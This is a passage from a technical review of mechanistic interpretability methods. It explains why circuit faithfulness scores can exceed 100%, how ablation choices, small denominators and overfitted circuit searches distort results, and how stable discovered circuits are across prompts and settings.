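Palit and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace a language model's computation backwards from a probe's score. Researchers usually trace back from the logit of the next word, to find which latents raised it. Starting from the probe's score shows which latents made a property such as toxicity detectable, even if the model never expresses it.

Palit and colleagues used the resulting graphs to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer. They described the graphs with 35 measures, such as how concentrated the influence was in a few latents. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a prediction based on the layer alone. Accurate probes tended to have graphs dominated by a few strong latents.

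The latents also show what the probes had learned. For truthfulness, a leading latent responded to place names, which is useful if many of the false statements resemble "The capital of France is Berlin". For reasoning, one latent appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts, and it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". It probably detects the form of the question rather than the reasoning needed to answer it. So a circuit can be completely faithful to a probe and still have little to do with the property the probe is named after. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that probes may capture style when style and label are correlated in the training data.

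If the probe is overfitted, its circuit will also include latents that matter only because the probe's weights fit chance patterns in the training data. A high faithfulness score doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well the circuit reproduces the probe's output, including its errors. Tracing circuits for several probes trained on different samples would help, since latents that appear in only one circuit are likely to be there by chance.

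Palit and colleagues tested their circuits by how far ablation lowered the probe's raw score, but a lower score doesn't necessarily make the probe less accurate. For sentiment, the most informative latent was present in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews. Removing it would lower both groups' scores by about the same amount, so the probe would separate them almost as well as before. They also found a separation between the latents behind a probe and those behind the next word, but it failed one test in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, where ablating the latents specific to the truthfulness probe left its score at 0.11.

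Some tasks don't require a trained probe. Tsui and colleagues needed one because ESM2 is trained to fill in hidden amino acids, but biologists mostly use it to study a protein's family or function. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends cross-layer transcoders to ProGen3, which generates proteins, so a circuit could be judged by the model's own predictions.

In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) replaced the probe with a fixed formula. They studied a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of a moving person. They calculated the average Doppler frequency of each predicted signal, then checked whether it rose and fell in proportion to the person's speed, as physics requires. A circuit of about half the model's 18 components recovered 91% of the model's agreement with this physical law. The formula has no weights to estimate, so it cannot overfit,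 but a circuit could still score above 100% if the rest of the model made the predictions less consistent with the law.

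## Why do circuits judged without a probe also score above 100%?

When researchers use the model's own output to score a circuit, they don't fit anything to labels. The weights that turn activations into logits come from the model's original training and are the same for the circuit and the whole model. The ratio of features to labelled examples, which explains many small probes' wins and perhaps some of ProtoMech's, therefore can't explain why these circuits score above 100%. Testing a circuit on more prompts would make its score more precise, but would not move it towards 100%.

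A circuit judged without a probe can score above 100% even if the search that found it and the average used for mean ablation are perfect. The circuit may leave out components that work against the answer, the ablation may put the model in a state it never normally reaches, or the denominator of the score may be close to zero. Data can also affect the result before scoring, because the search can overfit the prompts it uses and mean ablation needs an average over reference prompts, though not their labels.

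### The original tests

The indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 has become the standard test case for circuit scores. It accounted for 87% of the model's performance at identifying indirect objects. They sorted its 26 attention heads into seven classes. The heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

Faithfulness and completeness both look for missing parts. Their third test, minimality, looks for superfluous ones. It requires that every component v in the circuit C matter once some set K of the other components is gone. In symbols, at least one K must make

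|m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)|

large. The set K is there because of backups. Suppose two heads can each supply the whole answer, and either takes over when the other fails. Removing one head changes nothing, so a simpler test would call both superfluous. With the first head already gone, removing the second costs everything, so both pass. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three tests supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

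### Components that work against the answer

In the earlier example, a model gave "are" a logit 4.0 higher than "is" after "The keys on the table", and 0.5 higher with everything ablated. Suppose the components supporting "are" add 6.0 to this gap and others subtract 2.5, so that 0.5 + 6.0 − 2.5 = 4.0. A circuit that keeps 4.8 of the support and none of the opposition has a gap of 5.3 and scores 4.8/3.5, or 137%. A circuit that keeps only 3.5 of the support and none of the opposition scores exactly 100%, because the 2.5 of support it omits, over 40% of the total, cancels out the 2.5 of opposition it omits.

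In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) reported a circuit that scored 348%. They studied sentences that mislead the reader at first. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. In the small language model Pythia-70m, they estimated how much each SAE latent shifted the balance between the two continuations, and kept the 65 latents with the largest effects in either direction. For another type of sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", a circuit of 155 latents scored only 20%.

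Hanna and Mueller treat both scores as signs that the circuits lack important latents. They think the circuit that scored 3.48 probably omits many latents that push in the opposite direction. When they lowered the threshold for inclusion, the score slowly and unevenly approached 1, but it took many hundreds of latents to get close. The threshold applied equally to both directions, so if they are right, the missing opposing effect was spread over many latents that were each too weak to be included.

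The same imbalance can also push a score far below zero. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) ranked the edges of a further-trained GPT-2 by the absolute size of their estimated effect on the indirect-object task. The top 32 edges scored −108%, the top 128 scored 13% and the top 1,000 scored 87%. Elimadi suggests this is probably because ranking by absolute size includes edges that work against the answer. If these enter before enough supporting edges, the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

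### Activations outside their normal range

A component that neither supports nor opposes the answer can affect the score, because a transformer divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before computing logits. Suppose this vector has a part of length 3 that favors the right answer and an unrelated part, at right angles to it, of length 4. The total length is 5, so the answer's share after division is 3/5 = 0.6. If setting the components outside the circuit to zero shrinks the unrelated part to 2.25, the total length falls to 3.75 and the answer's share rises to 3/3.75 = 0.8. With a floor of zero, the circuit scores 0.8/0.6, or 133%, although the ablation removed nothing that opposed the answer. If the unrelated part is the same for every prompt, mean ablation preserves it and the score is 100%.

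Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such choices mattered in practice. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit under variations of the original test. In that test, Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of whole heads with its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

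| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate every head outside the circuit's word positions too | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the right answer second | Higher |

Ablating edges at the word positions the circuit specifies gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because this method is the closest to the original hypothesis, which specified edges. One possible reason for the high score is that edge ablation also cuts connections between the circuit's own heads that the hypothesis doesn't mention, and some of these may carry signals that oppose the answer. Ablating whole heads leaves those connections in place.

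Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and illustrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the transformer carries only information about position. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, because positions are the same for every input, so the edge can be left out. An earlier study had found that three automatic search methods failed to recover the full circuit, but it used replacement to search for the circuit and zeroing to define the correct one. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

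### An in-context-learning circuit, before and after

The choice of ablation values still matters in current work. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in a prompt. Their prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in natural-log units (nats).

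In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads copy the label of matching examples, while about two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label. Removing the brake heads nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and replaced the output of every other attention head at the prompt's final position, where the model gives its answer. The first reference value they discuss is each head's average output on ordinary text, and the second is its output on another prompt with the same pair of labels. They report results for the second as differences from the intact model, which the table converts to margins.

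| Heads kept | Reference for the other heads | Margin, "foo"/"bar" labels | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | None | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 67 named heads | Ordinary text | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| 67 random heads | Ordinary text | −0.79 | −0.83 |
| No heads | Ordinary text | −0.81 | −0.82 |
| 79 named heads | Matched prompt | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | Matched prompt | 1.44 | 2.40 |
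| Random heads, for comparison with the 189 | Matched prompt | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| No heads | Matched prompt | −0.14 | 0.19 |

When the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages over ordinary text, keeping the 67 named heads worked no better than keeping random heads or none. Gao and Gao explain that these averages are 2.5 times further from the heads' real outputs than averages over the test prompts are. Replacing about a thousand heads' outputs with them gave the later layers input unlike any they had received before, so the test no longer distinguished a good set of heads from a bad one.

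Two things changed between that test and the one in which the circuit beat the model. First, the matched reference kept activations in their normal range, and named heads then did much better than random ones. Second, the circuit grew from 67 heads to 189. A head-by-head search added 12, and a later search using meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", added 110. With the no-heads margin as the floor, the 79-head circuit scores 59% on "foo"/"bar" labels and 51% on rare words, while the 189-head circuit scores 229% and 233%.

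The circuit scores above 100% because the later-layer heads it leaves out lower the margin on balance. Removing the leftover heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 on "foo"/"bar" labels and 0.99 on rare words, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete in these layers because removing the leftover heads doesn't reduce the margin. The circuit does include the heads needed for a high margin, but as a description of what the model does, it omits much of the activity that lowers the margin. The margin-lowering heads they did identify show that such activity can serve a purpose.

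Their results also show how easily the reference can leak information. In an early version, the matched prompt was often the same list of sentences with a different pair of invented labels, so the replaced heads could still carry information about the right answer. The 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on "foo"/"bar" labels, but with the correct reference it fell short by 0.28 nats.

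The circuit has no small core of heads. Removing any one head loses at most 0.14 nats, and no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which would check whether each head matters once others are removed.

### Small denominators

If ablating everything barely changes the model's score, the denominator of the ratio is close to zero, so a small error in the circuit becomes a huge percentage.

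Suppose the floor is zero and there are two prompts. On the first, the model's logit gap is 4.0 and the circuit's is 3.2, so the circuit scores 80%. On the second, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.5, so it scores 500%. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 1.85/2.05, or 90%. Averaging the two percentages gives 290%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. When Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead, the indirect-object circuit scored substantially higher, and on a few sentences it scored tens of thousands of percent.

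This may partly explain the score of 3.48, because Hanna and Mueller averaged the ratios of individual sentences. If 23 of the 24 sentences of that type had scored exactly 1, a single sentence with a ratio of about 60 would have raised the average to 3.48. The score fell slowly towards 1 as they added latents, which supports their explanation, but the individual ratios would show how much a few sentences contributed.

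Wu and Barez (2026) found small denominators in *Query Circuits* while looking for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They gave Llama-3.2-1B multiple-choice questions about marketing. The score was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The floor was the model's score on a corrupted version of the question, with the key information removed.

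| Question | Whole model | Floor | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% |

On the first question, the circuit differs from the model by only 0.14, but the denominator is 0.12. On the second, the model favored the right option more strongly when the question was corrupted, so the denominator is negative and the circuit scores 132% even though it favors the right option less than the model does. A score above 100% therefore doesn't always mean that the circuit outperformed the model.

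### Separate measures for performance and similarity

Mueller and colleagues addressed the two meanings of "faithfulness" by splitting it into two measures. Both use the usual ratio f, calculated for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them:

- The **integrated circuit performance ratio** (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better, and a score above 100% raises it.
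- The **integrated circuit-model distance** (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line at f = 1. Zero is best, and overshooting counts against a method as much as undershooting.

Wu and Barez adapted the second idea to single circuits as normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1).

The metric equals 1 for a circuit that matches the model exactly and 0 for one that differs from the model by at least as much as the floor does.

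Suppose a search method finds circuits at the ten MIB sizes that score, from smallest to largest, 10%, 20%, 40%, 70%, 100%, 130%, 140%, 130%, 110% and 100%. The circuit that scores 140% contains a tenth of the edges. A second method has the same scores at the five smallest sizes. At the larger sizes, its scores fall below 100% by as much as the first method's exceed it, so its circuit with a tenth of the edges scores 60%.

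| Measure | Overshooting method | Undershooting method |
|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NDF of the circuit with a tenth of the edges | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first method scores higher on CPR, while the two score equally on CMD and NDF. The choice of measure affects rankings in practice. One method in the benchmark, uniform gradient sampling, learns which edges it can drop without changing the model's output. It was competitive with the best methods on CMD but less so on CPR.

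The areas give equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so small circuits have little effect on them. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the edges account for four fifths of the total weight, and those with less than 2% account for about a fiftieth. If the first method's circuit with 1% of the edges scored 348% instead of 70%, the method's CMD would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17. Researchers mostly want to study small circuits, so they should also look at the curve itself.

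NDF removes the extreme percentages but still depends on the denominator. Wu and Barez's three circuits score 0, 0.68 and 0. The first misses the full model's score by 0.14 and gets the lowest possible NDF, but the same miss would score 0.72 if corrupting the question had changed the model's score by 0.5. NDF also gives 0 to any circuit at 200% or more, the same as a circuit at 0%. The 189-head circuit therefore scores no better than keeping no heads at all, although it obviously contains much of the mechanism.

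Researchers using any of these measures still have to choose an ablation. Mueller and colleagues standardized that choice in their benchmark by pairing every prompt with a fixed alternative prompt, whose activations replace those outside the circuit. This makes scores comparable, but they still depend on the alternative prompt. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, circuits that one search method found with these replacements had a CMD of 0.03, close to the best in the benchmark. Circuits that the same method found with average activations had a CMD of 0.29, and those it found with replacement values trained for the task had 0.30. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected the gap between the searches, because only the first used the same ablation as the test.

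### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A circuit can match the model's score exactly and still omit a backup route. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyzes such omissions by treating connections as logic gates. Suppose components A₁ and A₂ both feed into B. In an AND gate, B works only if both inputs are present, in an OR gate either is enough, and in an ADDER gate each contributes separately.

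The usual search method, noising, starts with a normal run of the model and corrupts one connection at a time. Denoising starts with a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time.

| Gate | Corrupt one input in a normal run | Restore one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | B stops working | No change |
| OR | No change | B works again |
| ADDER | B loses part of its input | B regains part of its input |

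Noising therefore finds complete AND and ADDER gates but can miss inputs to OR gates. When a step-by-step search corrupts A₁, the output doesn't change, so the search discards A₁. A₂ is now essential, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because A₁ can still activate the gate without A₂. A method that estimates each effect separately in the intact model misses both inputs. Denoising has the opposite weakness and can miss inputs to AND gates.

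These gates also affect whether a circuit scores above 100%. If B makes the answer less likely, leaving out one input to an AND gate disables B and raises the circuit's score. Leaving out one input to an OR gate has no effect, whether B helps or hurts, so we can't detect a missing OR input from a faithfulness score, above or below 100%.

The paper addresses this by running both searches. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those only denoising finds to OR gates, and those both find to ADDER gates. The authors tested this in GPT-2 on three tasks, with three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal sizes, removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, while faithfulness was about the same. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. On the indirect-object task, with one method and 5,000 edges, two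 runs disagreed on about 510 fewer edges on average. In that task, inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, as backups would, while inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions.

The sorting depends on how well the two searches work. If noising returns many more edges than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like parts of AND gates, so the authors kept the two circuits the same size. They also acknowledge that equal faithfulness makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits.

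Real heads can also interact in ways that a search over single components will miss. In Gao and Gao's study, removing the unnamed heads of layers 22 and 23 together lowered the margin on rare-word labels by 0.36 nats, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to a loss of only 0.01. Removing some of these heads raised the margin when the others were still in place, but not once the others were gone.

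## Can the search for a circuit overfit too?

A researcher who judges a circuit by the model's own output still fits the choice of components to data, even without training a probe. GPT-2 has about 32,000 edges between its components, and a search may use only a few hundred prompts to decide which ones belong in the circuit. Each decision is a free parameter, like a probe's weight, so the search may keep some edges only because of the prompts that happened to be in the sample.

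### Learning a mask

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, search for circuits by training a mask, which has one adjustable number for each edge. The model's own weights stay fixed. The main steps are:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version, such as the same sentence with different names, and record the model's activations on it.
2. Give every edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. The edge carries z times its normal activation plus (1 − z) times its activation on the corrupted prompt, so z = 1 keeps the edge and z = 0 ablates it.
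3. Measure how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical.
4. Adjust all the mask values by gradient descent to reduce this distance, with a penalty that forces more and more edges out as training proceeds.
5. Round each value to 0 or 1. The edges with a value of 1 form the circuit.

The largest case was CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". The model has 3,872,820 edges and the training set had 3,840 expressions, or about 1,000 edges per example. The medical probes had less than one neuron per example. With one style of prompt, the search kept 1,041 edges. Specifying which 1,041 takes about 13,800 bits, while the true-or-false answers to the whole training set take at most 3,840 bits. Judging by these counts alone, the search could easily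 have memorised the answers.

The circuit nevertheless worked well on examples outside its training set. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate test data because earlier studies had tested circuits on the same prompts they used to find them. The circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model, although the two gave different answers to one question in ten.

A second experiment suggests that the search overfit modestly. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the search went over each of 200 training prompts about 480 times. The resulting circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model. With 100,000 training prompts, a circuit of the same size had a divergence of 0.20.

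### Circuits that the model does not use

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. To find circuits for 20 simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they learned masks over neurons and other small units. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall performance.

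Their search can overfit in more ways than a single mask can. It rewards a circuit for doing the task well, not for behaving like the full model. The researchers also ran the pruning 256 times for each model-task pair to tune its settings. They then fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's logits, and they say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

A replication in early 2026, on tasks in ordinary English, confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But it also found circuits that did things the original model did not:

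- **A nonsense task.** The researcher asked for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when", where the model would normally say "he" or "she". Pruning found one with about 30 units that was right over 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 units. The model already distinguished the names by gender, so the mask probably only had to connect that information to different words.
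- **A missing step.** In the original model, an attention head picked out the name in the sentence. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only units that responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else.
- **Changed roles.** One unit responded positively to male names in the original model and negatively to female names in the circuit.
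- **A different rule.** In sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. The training sentences always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target error on the training task, and many of their circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

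More training sentences of the same kind would not have prevented the last failure, because both rules fit every such sentence. The rules give different answers only on sentences with two men or two women.

These results are a reason for caution about the pruning method, but they don't prove that the original circuits were wrong. The replication replaced the activations of excluded units with zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations. In hindsight, the researcher thought averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also have evidence that one of their circuits describes the full model. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, which suggests that long lists should dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model did make those mistakes.

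In earlier work, researchers found masks that made untrained networks with random weights perform well on image tasks. A masked network can therefore perform a task that the full network never learned.

One suggested remedy is to vary which excluded units are ablated. If a search always ablates all of them together, it can end up excluding units whose effects happen to cancel out. When the test ablates random subsets, or subsets chosen to do the most damage, those effects no longer reliably cancel.

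### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

Researchers can search for a direction in a layer's activations instead of a set of edges. They run the model on prompt B but replace the activation's component along the direction with its value on prompt A. If the output changes as expected, they conclude that the direction carries the information that distinguishes the prompts.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed how this can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is zero on both prompts. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching either coordinate alone has no effect. But patching from A into B along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) turns B's activation into (0, 1). The second coordinate now changes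 the output, although the model didn't use it on either prompt.

They found a real example in GPT-2's indirect-object task. They used gradient descent to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. About 500 examples were enough to find such directions, although each has 3,072 coordinates. Patching along the direction removed 46.7% of the logit gap between the two names, but patching the entire layer, which contains that direction, widened the gap by 8%. When they dropped the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, the patch removed only 13.5%. In a similar check on a direction in the residual stream, the patch's effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

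Makelov and colleagues say their results suggest the illusion is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. But they measured these effects on separate test prompts, so the MLP direction did not work only on the examples used to find it. Testing on held-out prompts of the same kind can't reveal the illusion if the direction activates the same dormant pathway on all of them.

### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

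Shi and colleagues developed three strict tests for circuits:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. They allowed it to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the original model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

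They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known in advance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming variables in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
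| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit passes each of these tests if the data do not show a violation, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

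They also compared each of the four circuits from ordinary transformers with 100 random circuits. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits that contained 30%. So even the circuits that failed every strict test were far better than chance.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran a similar comparison on 75 circuits, using five Pythia models and a copying task. In this task, the model sees a series of words such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must answer "D". Every circuit beat all 100 random sets of the same number of edges. This test is easier to pass than that of Shi and colleagues, whose random circuits always connected the input to the output. Makou and colleagues' random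 sets did not have to, so many may not form a working path.

Neither comparison can rule out overfitting, because the random circuits weren't selected by a search. The circuit for the nonsense pronoun task would probably beat 100 random ones too. A stricter control would be to run the same search on an invented task, much as researchers train probes on shuffled labels, and measure how much larger or less accurate the resulting circuit is.

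### Searching again with different prompts

A search that overfits should return different circuits for different prompts. Makou and colleagues ran each search three times, with 1,050 new training sequences each time, and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the circuits overlapped.

| Model | Edges | Edges per training sequence | Share of edges kept | Overlap between repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
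| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 1.3 | 30.9% | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 10.9 | 12.3% | 0.589 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.5 | 9.1% | 0.478 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 76.7 | 4.4% | 0.446 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 76.7 | 2.8% | 0.385 |

Overlap was generally lower in models with more edges per sequence, as we would expect if the search overfits. But those models' circuits also contained a smaller share of the edges, which lowers the overlap expected by chance from about 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.01 in the largest.

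The differences hardly affected the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues had run separate searches for words of different frequency. Edges found only in one frequency group's circuits improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Keeping only the edges selected in most of the repeated searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points, which suggests that part of the variation was noise that averaging could remove.

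Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of circuit search in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on up to three standard tasks. They created 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit using each one. They also tested paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same general kind.

| Prompts for the new search | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the model's |
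|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, many of them repeated, which may partly explain why bootstrapping gave the least stable circuits. The paraphrase row leaves out the subject-verb task, where the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on about three quarters of prompts, so its 15% is not directly comparable with the other rows. Some Llama circuits also had fewer than ten edges, and two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 0.75.

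Méloux and colleagues traced part of the instability to differences in each edge's effect between prompts. In GPT-2, an edge's exact effect varied by about half its average size, and estimates from a common fast approximation varied by more than their average. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. They also point out that more prompts would reduce instability from sampling noise, but would not produce a single answer if several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

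A better way of scoring edges can reduce the noise without more prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studied a standard method that moves gradually from a corrupted prompt to a normal one. The method multiplies an edge's total change in activation by the average sensitivity of the output along the way. Suppose the activation rises by 1 in the first half, when the sensitivity is 1, and stays constant in the second half, when the sensitivity is 3. The average sensitivity is 2, so the standard score is 1 × 2 = 2, although the edge contributed only 1 × 1 = 1. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's change by that step's sensitivity and add up the results. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, their circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the standard method's did, and often more.

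They also found systematic differences. In GPT-2, sentences with different templates for the same subject-verb task fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. A search that averages over both groups may therefore return a mixture that depends on how many sentences of each kind the sample contains.

The researcher's choices can matter much more than the sample of prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had an overlap of only 0.04. Much of this is because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 1,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.01.

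Mahale then summarised each circuit in a short statement, like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying which layers were most involved and how widely the circuit was spread. Two of these circuits, picked at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Using the same sample of prompts would lower this by only 0.1 percentage points, while using the same evaluation measure would lower it by 13.8. Even among circuits of equal size, the statement about layers differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Mahale also found almost no agreement in how the circuits behaved, unlike Makou and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, and Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed.

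A researcher who tries many such settings and reports the best-scoring circuit also introduces the selection bias described earlier for probes.

### How far the comparison with regression goes

Learning a mask resembles fitting a regression with more features than examples. Many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and chance helps decide which one the search finds. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their search from 12 random starts, the circuits were almost equally faithful but overlapped by only about 0.5 to 0.7.

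Unlike a regression, however, a mask trained to reproduce the model's own output has no noisy labels to fit, because the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. The danger is that more than one circuit may fit the prompts, as happened with the sentences about Leo and Mia. In the earlier least-squares formula, this corresponds to the signal a probe misses when it has more features than examples, not to the error from noisy labels.

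A mask is also less flexible than least squares, which can match any training labels if it has enough features. A mask can only keep or remove computations the network already has, so it may not be able to fit an arbitrary task even with many edges. This may be why the CodeLlama circuit did well on new expressions despite the 1,000 edges per training example.

But a large network contains many computations, and removing some changes what the others do. The masks that succeeded with random weights show that choosing which weights to keep can be enough to do a task, even without training them. So a circuit that does the task on new prompts is good evidence that the network contains components that can do it, but weaker evidence that the full network does it that way.

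## What should count as 100%?

In the 200-feature example, the same small probe can score 258% or 132% depending on the ceiling, which is the score that counts as 100%. Researchers can choose from at least six ceilings.

| Ceiling | What it measures | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probe as trained | What one training recipe gets from all the features | Nothing extra | Any fault in the full probe raises the small probe's percentage |
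| Full probe with a tuned penalty | What a careful researcher could get from all the features with the same data | Validation data and many fits | Falls short of what the features contain if examples are scarce |
| Best probe at any subset size | The best result anyone found with this data | Probes at many sizes and an outer test loop | Luck inflates the highest of many scores |
| Full probe's score extrapolated to unlimited data | What this kind of probe could get from the features | Probes trained on several sample sizes | The curve may not have the assumed shape |
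| Limit set by label noise | The best that any predictor could do | Several labels per example | The limit may lie far above what the layer contains |
| The model's own behaviour | What the model does, right or wrong | The model's answer to each prompt | Averages can match while individual answers differ |

### Four percentages for one probe

The next table applies the first four ceilings to the example with 500 training examples. The small probe's R² is 0.427 throughout.

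| What counts as 100% | R² | Score of the 20-feature probe |
|---|---|---|
| Full probe, no penalty | 0.166 | 258% |
| Full probe, best ridge penalty | 0.325 | 132% |
| Best size tried (20 features) | 0.427 | 100% |
| Full probe with unlimited data | 0.500 | 85% |

The table omits the 20 features' true share of the explainable variance, which is 90% (0.45 out of 0.5). The 85% is lower because it divides the small probe's R² after training on 500 examples by the R² the full probe would reach with unlimited data. Errors in the 20 weights learned from those examples lower the small probe's R² from 0.45 to 0.427. The 85% therefore measures how close this trained probe comes to the best possible linear probe. Measuring how much of the information the 20 features hold requires extrapolating both probes' R² to unlimited data.

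With the best-size ceiling, no probe that the researcher tried can exceed 100%. In the study of false medical answers, Vankadaru and colleagues report a best small-probe AUROC of 0.863 for Llama. With that as the ceiling and 0.5 as the floor, the 500 random neurons score 99% and the full layer scores 87%. This ceiling needs nested cross-validation to avoid selection bias. It also depends on how thoroughly the researcher searched, so a later search that finds a better probe would lower every percentage already published.

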